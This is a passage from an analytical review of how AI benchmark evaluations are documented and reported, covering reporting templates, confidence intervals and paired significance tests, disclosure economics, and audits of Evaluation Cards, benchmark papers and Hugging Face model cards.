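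ISED allows evaluators to withhold dangerous details and expects more disclosure for higher-risk systems. It also expects report templates to become more common, and links to one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that wrote the draft guidance on benchmark evaluations. CAISI has apparently changed its name since then. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

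Under the CAISI draft's three practices on analysis and reporting, evaluators should analyse their results statistically, share details and data, and qualify their claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses each practice. The CAISI draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions alongside the totals, and it describes releasing transcripts, the full record of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

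The Princeton University researchers want transcripts to be a precondition for safety evaluations of agents. They used a language model to check transcripts from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, for violations of set rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across the models, which a table of final scores would not have shown. The researchers also want reports to include how much each task's outcome varies between runs and how much rewording the instructions changes scores.

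### A worked record

The following record is for an invented evaluation in which an outside firm tested a chatbot on 100 questions about government services. It starts from the Canadian list and adds the details that the other formats require.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intent | To decide whether the model can draft replies for enquiry-desk staff, who will check every draft |
| Construct | Factual accuracy about federal services |
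| Benchmark | 100 private questions, 70 in English and 30 in French; reference answers correct on 1 September 2026 |
| Model | Version 0901, through the developer's own API, with no search tool |
| Settings | Temperature 0.5; limit of 2,000 tokens; one attempt per question; prompt attached |
| Scoring | A second model compares answers with the references; its version and prompt attached; staff checked 25 verdicts and disagreed with one |
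| Result | 83 correct out of 100; 95% interval from 74% to 89%; two answers hit the token limit and count as wrong |
| Limits | Single questions only; too few French questions for a reliable separate score |
| Conflicts | The developer paid for the evaluation |
| Data | A file with the verdict on each question, without the question text |

An EvalCard would reduce most of this to the benchmark's name, a metric and the number 83. The result would meet an Evaluation Card's minimum requirements for reproducibility because it is reported with a temperature and a length limit, but outsiders still couldn't rerun the test because the questions are private.

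The figures of 83% and 74% to 89% come from ISED's post. The range matches a Wilson interval, a standard method for calculating the uncertainty in a proportion. It treats the 100 questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones, and finds every true success rate p that is reasonably compatible with 83 correct answers. At 95% confidence, that means every p within 1.96 standard errors of 0.83:

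|0.83 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100)

Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives a quadratic whose roots are the two ends of the interval:

1.0384p² − 1.6984p + 0.6889 = 0

The roots are p ≈ 0.745 and p ≈ 0.891. The interval extends 8.5 points below the score but only 6.1 above it, because a success rate nearer 50% produces more variable results than one nearer 100%.

Suppose a second model gets 87 of the same questions right. Its Wilson interval runs from 79% to 92%, which overlaps with the first model's between 79% and 89%. ISED says that when intervals overlap, there might be no statistical reason to think either model is better. The "might" matters because overlap alone doesn't settle the question. If the second model had got 93 right, its interval would have been 86% to 97%, which still overlaps with the first. But a standard test of the difference, treating the two sets of answers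 as independent, would give a p-value of about 0.03. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

Both models answered the same questions, however, so their sets of answers are not independent. A paired test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, because the rest don't help to separate the models. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either one. The exact version of this test is McNemar's exact test.

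The total scores don't reveal how many disagreements there were. For each pair of scores below, the table gives the two extreme possibilities.

| Scores | Both right | Only first model right | Only second model right | Both wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 and 87, fewest disagreements | 83 | 0 | 4 | 13 | 0.125 |
| 83 and 87, most disagreements | 70 | 13 | 17 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 83 and 90, fewest disagreements | 83 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0.016 |
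| 83 and 90, most disagreements | 73 | 10 | 17 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first row, all four disagreements favour the second model. The chance of four coin tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so a lead of four questions can't be significant by this test, whatever the pattern of answers. Scores of 83 and 90 could be fairly strong evidence for the second model or hardly any, and a reader would need both models' question-by-question results to know which.

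Few reports publish those results. The file in the worked record would be enough for a comparison, as long as the second evaluator used the same questions, numbering and scoring rule. The file can omit the text of the questions, so evaluators can share it without exposing a private test. Several attempts per question would make the comparison more reliable.

### Filling in forms by hand or by software

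The worked record has ten rows, so a laboratory that runs 40 benchmarks on every new model would have to fill in 400 rows per model. Much of that information already exists in model cards, papers and the harness's files. Reuel and colleagues argue that such forms take authors a lot of work, make teams repeat each other's work and leave the results in separate documents that are hard to compare. They add that these forms have rarely been adopted.

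People also make mistakes when filling in forms. In the Eval Factsheets examples, the MT-Bench record gives a size of 80 questions but describes the design as a "continuous arena with periodic updates". That description fits Chatbot Arena, which the same record lists as a similar benchmark. The ImageNet record reports 14 million images, but its development, validation and test sets add up to 1.35 million. Those sets come from the smaller ImageNet challenge, which the record also lists separately. If the form's designers can mix up two benchmarks in their own examples, engineers filling it in under a release deadline probably will too.

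Automatic documentation takes less work, but its accuracy depends on the source. The temperature and token limit are stored in the harness that used them, so software can copy them into a record with almost no risk of error. Interpreting a paper is harder, and a language model that writes a benchmark's description may present an aim as a finding or attach the wrong risk. Evaluation Cards import the descriptions from Auto-BenchmarkCards unchanged, so any mistakes would carry over into the completeness and provenance signals. Anyone can report an error, but only after it has appeared.

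Empty fields can also mislead readers. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks in the Evaluation Cards collection have a matching record from Auto-BenchmarkCards. The other 424 may have excellent documentation that the software hasn't processed. The coalition describes an empty field as "a claim not made", which is fair if the author never published the information. If the software missed it, the card wrongly makes the author look secretive.

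Software can't recover what nobody wrote down, such as why an evaluator chose a metric or abandoned an earlier prompt. Automation also removes the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to encourage.

Sokol and colleagues generated draft cards from papers and then asked the benchmarks' authors to correct them. Dhar and colleagues likewise suggest software that drafts fields for authors to review. This saves a lot of typing, but an author in a hurry may approve a plausible draft without reading it closely. It would probably be safer for the harness to record the settings and individual results as it runs, and for a person to write the intent, limits and conflicts of interest from scratch.

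## Why documentation might raise quality, and why it might not

Writing down an evaluation's intent and limits by hand takes time that a team could spend on the evaluation itself. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 papers with findings about their use in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*. They found plausible accounts of how documentation could help, but little direct evidence that it improves how organisations govern AI.

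Documentation might improve benchmarks in four main ways. Authors may notice faults as they write (reflection), readers may stop using evaluations that look weak once documented (selection), reviewers may require authors to add missing items (enforcement), and outsiders may find errors by comparing many records (accumulation). Each would have different effects, so a study could find evidence for one and against another.

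### Reflection

An author who has to report how many answers hit the length limit must first count them, and most who found a share as high as the 59.2% in Verma's GSM8K run would want to raise the limit. If reflection works this way, evaluations should improve somewhat even when nobody outside the team reads the form.

The effect of documentation on quality depends largely on which fields authors have to fill in. An engineer could copy "stop at the first line break" into a settings field without realising that this setting would cut a model off before it answered, as happened with RedSage-Bench. The engineer would be more likely to notice the fault when filling in a field for the share of empty answers, because reporting a consequence of the settings requires measuring it. Letting software fill in the settings would therefore probably do little to reduce how much authors reflect on their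 evaluations.

Authors can also admit a fault instead of fixing it. Writing "some reference answers may be wrong" takes a minute, while rechecking 500 answers may take a week. Reflection is most likely to lead authors to fix a fault when the fix is quick or when admitting the fault would embarrass them, and they are only embarrassed if they expect someone to read the admission.

In practice, people often fill in forms after the work is done. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners short of time copy text from other systems' documentation, or leave questions blank when they would have to look for the answer. They forget details they didn't record at the time, and reconstructing them later is slow and error-prone. They also have weak incentives to document well, because the people who benefit from documentation are often not the ones who write it, and many practitioners think it counts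 for less in promotions than building products.

A team that fills in the form late can still fix faults that are quick to repair. If the team has saved the model's answers, it can correct a bad scoring rule and rescore them in minutes. Correcting the length limit means running the model again. Replacing badly chosen questions may mean starting over, which hardly any team will do just before a deadline. Late forms should therefore improve scoring and perhaps settings, but only early ones are likely to improve the questions or the definition of the construct. Winecoff and Bogen recommend documenting the development process while it is under way.

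### Selection

Documentation could raise the quality of the benchmarks in use without making any benchmark author more careful. If a benchmark's record shows that a tenth of its reference answers are wrong, leaderboard operators can drop it and developers can stop quoting it. If documentation works this way, use of a benchmark should fall relative to similar benchmarks after its record reveals a serious fault.

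But most readers look at the score and never open the record. Even those who know about the fault may keep using the benchmark because everyone else has reported results on it. A developer who switches to a better test can no longer compare its model with older ones.

Selection doesn't need many careful readers, though. If the operator of a popular leaderboard reads the record and removes the benchmark, thousands of people who never read the record will stop seeing the score. *Transparent to whom?*, an article on algorithms in public and private organisations, concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. For benchmarks, that audience could be small, as long as other people follow its choices.

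### Why silence might count as bad news

Developers of the worst benchmarks have the most reason to leave things out. But in the early 1980s, economists worked out why sellers of bad products might disclose their quality anyway. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty.

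We can apply the same reasoning to benchmarks. Suppose that five authors each know what share of their reference answers is wrong: 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. If all five stay silent, readers can only assume the average, 6%, so the authors with 2% and 4% gain by publishing their figures. Readers now assume 8% for the other three, so the author with 6% publishes too. The two remaining authors average 9%, so the one with 8% publishes. Only the author with 10% is still silent, and readers can infer that figure. Economists call this unraveling.

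Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a version of the result for a salesman and a buyer. In simplified form, let q be a product's true quality and b the quality that the buyer infers from the salesman's report. The salesman can always reveal q, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate:

b ≥ q for every product

A rational buyer's estimates of quality are right on average, so the average estimate over all products equals the average true quality. If the buyer never underestimates a product, he can't overestimate one either, because that would raise the average estimate above the average quality. The salesman therefore gains nothing by hiding information.

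If this theory described AI evaluation, nearly all authors would disclose voluntarily and nobody would need a compulsory standard. Published reports leave out far too much for the theory to hold, so at least one of its conditions must fail, and several probably do.

In the theory, sellers can't lie, but an author can enter the wrong temperature in a record with little risk of being caught. Outsiders would have to rerun the evaluation to find the error, and even then the difference might look like noise.

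Statements also have to be easy to make and check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is not. A token limit is like the diamond's weight, while a claim to measure reasoning is more like the doctor's claim. Grossman shows that sellers who can't prove quality can offer a warranty against a visible failure, such as a car breaking down. An evaluator could similarly promise to withdraw a score if an independent rerun fell outside a stated margin. But that would guarantee only that the score is reproducible, since the rerun would use the same questions whether or not they were good.

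Readers must also know that the author has the information. Suppose five more authors have never checked their reference answers, and readers expect their error rates to average 6% too. The authors with 2%, 4% and 6% still publish. The silent group then consists of the authors with 8% and 10% and the five who never checked, and readers expect it to average 6.9%. The author with 8% would look worse by publishing, so the unraveling stops and readers can't tell the two bad benchmarks from the unchecked ones.

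A form could fix this by having separate answers for "not checked" and "checked but not disclosed". If authors answered truthfully, readers could tell the two bad benchmarks from the unchecked ones, and the unraveling would resume. But an author who feared a bad result could still choose not to check and so have nothing to disclose.

The theory works best when readers agree on what counts as better. Hotz and Xiao (2006) show in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that when products have several attributes and buyers have different tastes, a firm may stay silent whether its quality is high or low, even if disclosure is free. Readers would likewise disagree about some features of benchmarks. Some would count private test questions as a strength because they reduce the risk of contamination, and others as a weakness because they stop outsiders from rerunning the test. When documentation doesn't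 mention such a feature, readers can't easily interpret the omission.

Finally, readers need enough time to take everything in. Milgrom also finds that when a buyer can absorb only some of the available facts, the salesman can report just the most favourable ones. If a developer has results on 20 comparable benchmarks but readers will look at only five, the developer can show the best five. A sceptical reader would assume that the other 15 were no better than the worst of those five, but wouldn't know how much worse they were.

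### Whether people do infer the worst

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, much as the theory assumes. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they had repeated feedback.

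Jin and colleagues also recorded players' beliefs. Senders' expectations of how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld. Withholding bad news was therefore often a sensible response to receivers' trust.

A simple laboratory game differs greatly from a model announcement, and professional buyers may be warier than the game's players. But buyers rarely get the feedback that might teach them to be wary. A hospital manager whose new model performs poorly, for example, will probably never learn whether an unreported setting inflated its benchmark score. The result without feedback is therefore probably the better guide to how people read evaluation reports.

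Milgrom's result requires a buyer who can detect that the salesman is withholding something, but a reader of an ordinary announcement can easily overlook what isn't there. Formats that display missing fields let readers see the omission. "Gaps are data" is one of the principles of Evaluation Cards, and the EvalEval Coalition describes silence about a safety benchmark as information in itself. Readers still have to judge how suspicious to be, though, and if almost every record has the same gap, they may reasonably treat it as normal.

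An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, argues that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For evaluations, a database could do this by showing how far independent reruns differed from the original scores when reports left out the same information. That would give readers some of the feedback they normally lack.

### Enforcement

A reviewer reading an ordinary paper has to notice missing details unaided. On a standard form, a blank beside "number of runs" is obvious even to someone who has never run a benchmark, and the reviewer can ask the author to fill it in. Requiring the form could work even on authors who don't care about quality, as long as the reviewer can reject their work. Enforcement should therefore help most where someone has that power, and mainly with items that a reviewer can check. The benefit should fade if the checks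 stop.

Asking for an item is much quicker than checking the answer. Suppose a reviewer has six papers, each with a 28-field record. At two minutes per field, checking them all would take more than five and a half hours, and two minutes isn't enough to check that the harness used the stated temperature. Many reviewers will just check that each field contains something. Authors who know this can fill in the fields without much care, and conferences with compulsory checklists have already had this problem.

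Reviewers could check a few entries at random instead. Say that a careless entry saves the author s days of work, reviewers check it with probability p, and being caught costs the author L days. Care then pays when:

pL > s

If a careless entry saves a researcher one day and reviewers check one entry in 20, being caught has to delay the researcher by more than 20 days to deter carelessness. Resubmitting a paper to another conference can easily take several months, so occasional checks could be enough. But the original conference would have to be willing to reject papers over false entries.

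A company announcing a model on its own website faces no such reviewer. It can hire an outside evaluator, but the evaluator may not be impartial. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economic literature, Dranove and Jin (2010) treat it as an open question whether certifiers necessarily report unbiased and accurate information. An evaluator who hopes for another contract from the same developer has a reason to be lenient.

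### Accumulation

LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores each look unremarkable alone, but the gap between them is a reason to examine the evaluation harnesses. With comparable records, people who ran neither evaluation can notice such gaps, and software can search thousands of records for them. A single correction then helps everyone who later uses the benchmark.

If documentation raises quality by accumulating records that people can compare, they should find more errors once the records are in a common format, including errors in old evaluations for which nobody filled in a form. The benefit should grow slowly, because comparison requires at least two records, and so far most combinations of model and benchmark in the Evaluation Cards collection have results from only one party. Comparison also misses errors that the records share, such as when two laboratories use the same faulty answer key.

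Comparable records make authors easy to rank, which is a drawback. Once someone publishes a count of completed fields, authors have a reason to fill them with whatever looks rigorous. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, lists "transparency washing" and gaming the index among the known limitations of such exercises. For example, "Results may not generalise to other settings" is true of every benchmark, but it would count as a completed limitations field just as a measured error rate would. This could even make weak evaluations harder to spot, because a polished record can make a careless evaluation look careful.

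Documentation requirements may also lead authors who fill in the forms completely and truthfully to design worse benchmarks. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that experts who must justify themselves to the public may stop acting on reasons that only experts can appreciate. For example, a benchmark designer might choose multiple-choice questions because she can explain the scoring in one line, even though she believes that expert grading of written answers would be a better test.

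Standards can discourage empty entries by requiring data as well as prose. A file of question-by-question results lets outsiders recompute the score, and anyone who fabricates one risks being caught when someone else reruns a few questions. Software can also flag limitations paragraphs that are repeated across many records. These measures don't help with Nguyen's problem, because the designer in the example has nothing to hide. A standard could ease the pressure on her a little by letting designers cite expert judgement as a reason for a design choice.

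### Seeing an evaluation and governing a model

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) more broadly criticize transparency as a way to hold algorithms accountable. They dispute the assumption that people who can see a system know how it works and can govern it, and they set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. They write about computational systems in general, so some of their criticisms apply to evaluation reports better than others do.

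An evaluation protocol is much simpler and easier to understand by inspection than a large model, whose behavior nobody can predict by looking through its billions of parameters. An engineer who misunderstands a protocol will often find out by rerunning the test and getting a different score. But even a complete list of settings can't establish construct validity. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) draws on Ananny and Crawford to warn that information people can't understand may give them a false sense of power, and that it places the heaviest burden on those without technical training.

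Readers of a report may understand an evaluation's flaws without having the power to fix them. A buyer who discovers that a safety evaluation was poor can choose another product, if there is one, but can't make the developer run a better test. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) cites Ananny and Crawford, among others, for the point that organisations often keep bad practices unless the public or the government puts pressure on them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports a similar argument about regulation, that disclosure rules may be cheap and feasible to adopt without giving consumers protection they can act on. A reporting template can't supply the power to choose another product or to enforce better testing.

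According to *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), Ananny and Crawford also criticise the assumption that a system will stay the same while people observe it. Benchmark questions can stay fixed, but a company can replace the model behind a name such as gpt-4. An accurate record then describes a model that customers no longer use. A dated version number reduces the confusion, but it doesn't make the old result apply to the new model.

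The same summary includes the warning that visibility can do harm. Ananny and Crawford were concerned partly with the people whom transparency exposes, who seldom appear in a benchmark report. Evaluations are vulnerable in a different way, because publishing the test questions makes contamination more likely. Too much openness can therefore ruin the benchmark it was supposed to improve.

The table gives a prediction for each mechanism and a study that could test it. It does the same for the inference from silence, on which voluntary disclosure depends.

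| Mechanism | Prediction | Study that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Evaluations improve even if no outsider reads the form, and more so if authors write it early | Randomly assign teams to an early form, a late form or none; experts who can't see the forms rate the evaluations |
| Selection | Use of a benchmark falls after its record reveals a serious fault | Track use before and after, alongside similar benchmarks with no reported fault |
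| Inference from silence | Readers trust a score less when they can see that a field is blank | Show readers the same report with the blank field displayed or left out |
| Enforcement | Quality rises on the items that reviewers check, where they can reject work | Randomly assign submissions to detailed checks or ordinary review |
| Accumulation | People correct more errors once records are comparable, including errors in old evaluations | Convert a random half of existing records to a common format and count the corrections in both halves |

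## Audits of what is actually reported

Few evaluators appear to publish their settings voluntarily, judging by the public record. On 4 June 2026 the Evaluation Cards collection held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. Reuel and colleagues audited it with software that checks each record for missing fields. (The paper's abstract gives 101,843 results and the body 101,955, a difference too small to affect the percentages.) Other auditors have read benchmark papers by hand or searched thousands of model cards for section headings. All of them found large gaps, but the size depends heavily on where they looked and what they counted as reported.

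### The Evaluation Cards collection

Reuel and colleagues sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. Of these, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. The maximum answer length, which made Verma's GSM8K scores vary so widely, was missing from 95.6% of combinations, and the temperature was missing from 93.9%. No agent result included the evaluation plan or evaluation limits that agent benchmarks also need.

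For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the collection had reports from both the developer and a third party. On average, the third-party records contained 16.6% of the required settings, while the developers' records contained 0.0%. Because both reported on the same models and benchmarks, the gap can't come from developers choosing different tests.

The difference could, however, come from how the results reached the database. Outside evaluators often use public harnesses, from which the *Every Eval Ever* converters can copy settings directly. A developer's score is more likely to be typed in from an announcement. If the developer gave the temperature in a footnote and the contributor didn't copy it, that field is blank in the record. It would presumably also be blank for a model that offers no temperature setting. Finding out how many of the 180 developers' reports lacked the settings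 would require reading them.

Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is fair for readers who get their scores from leaderboards and databases, but less fair as a description of what developers have published.

The software affects the figure for benchmark documentation even more. The median benchmark had content in three of its 28 fields (10.7%), but Auto-BenchmarkCards, the source of most descriptive fields, covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the 118 benchmarks with results for GPT-5, the 64 with a description averaged 93% on completeness, and the other 54 averaged 11%.

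MMLU-Pro's score of 93% is also about as high as a benchmark could get. Two of the 28 fields, a link to a preregistered plan and a note on whether the benchmark is still maintained, were empty for the entire collection, and the other 26 make up 93% of the total. Benchmarks seem to cluster near the bottom of the scale or near this practical maximum, depending on whether the software has processed them. The median falls in the larger cluster, so it is a poor measure of how well authors document their benchmarks.

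The collection shows more reliably how rarely anyone checks a result. Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of pairs on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. An academic team that runs one safety benchmark on 100 open models adds 100 third-party pairs, whether or not the developers claimed anything, so the 0.8% figure doesn't mean that outsiders verify most developers' safety claims.

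Reuel and colleagues give two very different rates of disagreement for results that more than one party reported. In the first, scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with several reporters. In the second, they differed by that much in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%), where a group is a set of scores from different organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric. The paper presents the two rates as equivalent, but the first covers about 900 pairs, most of which probably had no scores on a shared metric to compare. If so, the second rate is the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree. It may still be too high for results in general, since evaluators have more reason to rerun a score that looks suspicious.

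Some disagreements may also be false alarms. GPT-5's published scores on MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations, which could easily come from different settings. Llama 3.2's scores on MMLU-Pro are much further apart, at 20.9% from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models with sizes from about one billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different models. Reuel and colleagues warn that software can create a similar false disagreement by merging two benchmarks under one name.

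### Twelve benchmark papers

Reading the original papers is slower than using a database, but it can reveal settings that the database never recorded. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) took this approach in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They had found two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which score to cite.

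One audit covered papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones with fixed questions. A single auditor read each paper and its public code repository and scored five fields as absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1).

| Field | Main requirements for full marks | Agent benchmarks (8) | Static benchmarks (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Exact version, number of tasks, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
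| Harness | Scaffold, tools, stopping rule, fixed copy of the software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Sampling method, attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Counts of failures by type and task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers got any credit for reporting what it cost to run the models. Cost matters when comparing agents because one that attempts a task once can get the same headline score as one that makes a thousand attempts and keeps the best.

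None of them fully specified the software environment either. Full marks required a digest, which is computed from the environment's contents and changes if they change. Several papers gave only a tag, a label that maintainers can later move to different software. The name gpt-4 can also come to refer to a different version of the model.

AgentBench had the highest score of the agent papers, 0.70, partly because it included a table of how often runs ended for each reason, such as an invalid action or a badly formatted answer. SWE-bench had one of the two lowest, 0.20. The paper predates most of the scaffolds people now use with the benchmark, and it tested models with a prompt and no agent loop, so the auditor gave it zero for the harness. Moghadasi and Ghaderi concede that another auditor might have marked that field "not applicable".

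Other scores look inconsistent. Under the written rules, a paper gets full marks for inference settings if it states its sampling method and the number of attempts per task. The SWE-bench paper states both, but the auditor marked it down to 0.5, partly because it doesn't name the software that ran its open model. AgentBench got 1.0 despite the same omission.

The cost field has a similar problem. MBPP, a static coding benchmark, got full marks for reporting the computing power and carbon emissions of training. SWE-bench reported that training one of its models took 20 hours on four graphics processors, but got zero because the auditor wanted the cost of running the test. If MBPP had also scored zero for cost, the average for static benchmarks would have dropped from 0.66 to 0.59.

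The auditor may have scored two of the agent papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, too low. Their web versions failed to load, so the auditor used only the abstracts and code repositories. Both papers got zero for their failure breakdown, a detail that would usually appear in the body of a paper or an appendix.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi partly attribute the low average for agent benchmarks to the harness field, which the static benchmarks don't have, but their own scores don't support this. The agent papers averaged 0.44 on the harness and 0.38 overall, so removing that field would lower their average to 0.36. The low average comes from the other fields, especially cost and benchmark identity.

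The averages are rough because one auditor covered only twelve papers. The finding that no agent paper reported running costs or digests is more reliable, although MLE-bench and OSWorld weren't read in full. The audit also covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks. A company that later reports a SWE-bench score may describe its scaffold much better, or not at all.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers, and conclude that harnesses that record settings automatically would help more than stricter peer review. The first finding is limited because the auditor didn't rerun anything, so a paper that reported the wrong temperature would have scored as well as one that reported the correct value.

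### Model cards and dataset cards

The longest series of counts comes from Hugging Face, where anyone who uploads a model or dataset can add a card. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that 39.6% of 55,280 models had non-empty cards in July 2022. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found 42.8% of 74,970 models that October, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) later found 67.0% of 1.86 million.

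Some of that growth is probably automatic. Most models on the site are adaptations of other models, and Laufer and colleagues found that cards get shorter and rely more on templates and generated text as developers adapt a model. The median card had 238 words. Already in 2022, 85% of the sections on environmental impact matched text that two model-training tools insert.

Datasets have fared worse. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) reports that 58.2% of the 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023 had a card, but only 30.9% had a card that wasn't empty.

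Authors who write model cards tend to describe how they built the model but not how well it works. Liang and colleagues searched 32,111 model cards for keywords that indicate each section. They found a training section in 74.3%, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. The share of cards with limitations and evaluation sections had been falling, while the share with a training section rose.

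A model card may include a heading with little or nothing under it. Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 378 model cards and found a section on intended use in 52.4%, but in 31% of the cards that section was blank. Two people classified the sections separately and then resolved their disagreements. This takes longer than a keyword search but is better at distinguishing sections with content from empty headings.

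Widely used models and datasets are much better documented. In October 2022, models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 47% had an evaluation section and 39% had a section on limitations. The gap was wider for datasets. Yang and colleagues found all five recommended sections in 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads.

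This is somewhat reassuring about baseline quality. A count of all 74,970 models gives a student's abandoned experiment the same weight as a model with millions of downloads. But the search detected no evaluation section in more than half of the top 100 model cards, and in the cards for the top 100 datasets, the section on biases, limitations and social impact made up only 2.1% of the text.

Popular models still tend to have longer cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models in a sample of 66,909 taken in February 2026. The median card length was 451 words for the most downloaded 10% and 234 words for the bottom 80%. The two groups overlap a lot, however. The reported effect size implies that a randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

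A longer card doesn't necessarily contain more evidence about performance. Popular cards had more code examples and links to papers, but Wu and colleagues found only a negligible difference in whether a model's metadata included test results. The comparison also doesn't show that longer cards attract users, because well-funded teams may build better models and also have more time to write. Liang and colleagues tested the effect on downloads directly by writing cards for 42 models.

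### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of the share of model cards that contain evaluation information range from 0% to 100%. The lowest is from *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), which used a tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, to turn each model's page into a machine-readable inventory called an AI bill of materials. The highest is from *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), which was based on a close reading of ten cards. A manual check of 500 models in *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) and a graded review of 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) produced estimates in between.

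| Audit | Cards or models | Method | Share with evaluation information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 | Software extracted a "metric" field | 0% |
| Oreamuno and colleagues | 378 | Two people sorted the sections | 6.9% had a "Metrics" section |
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 | Keyword search for an evaluation section | 15.4% |
| *Model Hubs and Beyond* | 500 | Manual inspection | About 26% |
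| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 | Grading on three levels of completeness | Over 90% |
| Puhlfürß and colleagues | 10 | Close reading against ethical guidelines | 100% |

The 0% is almost certainly a fault of the tool, which also found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. Oreamuno and colleagues had found an intended-use section in about half of their sample. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. Because several fields were always blank, no model scored above 68.7 out of 100.

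Their audit is more informative about fields that the tool can fill. Erfan and colleagues found limitations for 16.7% of models, close to the 17.4% that Liang and colleagues found with keywords almost four years earlier. The match may be a coincidence, since the samples differ and Erfan and colleagues included only models with more than 100 downloads. A simple count of descriptions would be misleading, because nearly every model had one, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions (0.22%) had meaningful content and the rest were placeholders.

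The choice of sample explains much of the difference at the other end of the table. Puhlfürß and colleagues took five cards that earlier researchers had praised and five from models that were trending on Hugging Face. All ten covered the data and results of training or evaluation, as one would expect from such a selection, but none explained how the developer protected the model against outside attacks or protected the privacy of people in the training data. The 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* covered a range of model types and sizes, so that sample probably includes fewer of the near-identical adaptations that fill a random sample.

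The audits also define evaluation information differently. The original model card format has nine sections, including "Metrics" and "Evaluation Data". A card that lists accuracy figures under "Results" instead might count as having evaluation information in one audit but not in another. None of these audits required the settings behind a score, so a card that reported only "accuracy: 91%" could pass most of them.

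### Whether the missing items mattered

Audits usually give every unreported detail the same weight, even though some omissions mislead readers more than others. Leaving out the temperature would probably have misled nobody about Epoch AI's GPQA-Diamond runs, but a good model could look useless if a report doesn't mention a tight limit on answer length.

The Evaluation Cards collection could help separate serious omissions from trivial ones if more organisations disclosed their settings. Researchers could then take the 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same result, and check whether scores agree more often when everyone has disclosed their settings. Only 3.5% of combinations in the collection have the minimum settings. If the 181 groups are typical, about six of them do, which is far too few for a comparison.

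Audits are also weak evidence of whether a standard changed anything. The share of Hugging Face models with a card rose by more than half between 2022 and 2025, and the site recommended a card template throughout. But automatic card-writing tools were also in use, and there is no comparison group of similar models whose developers never saw the template. Even a perfect documentation score would not show that a benchmark is good, which is why *BetterBench* also scores design.

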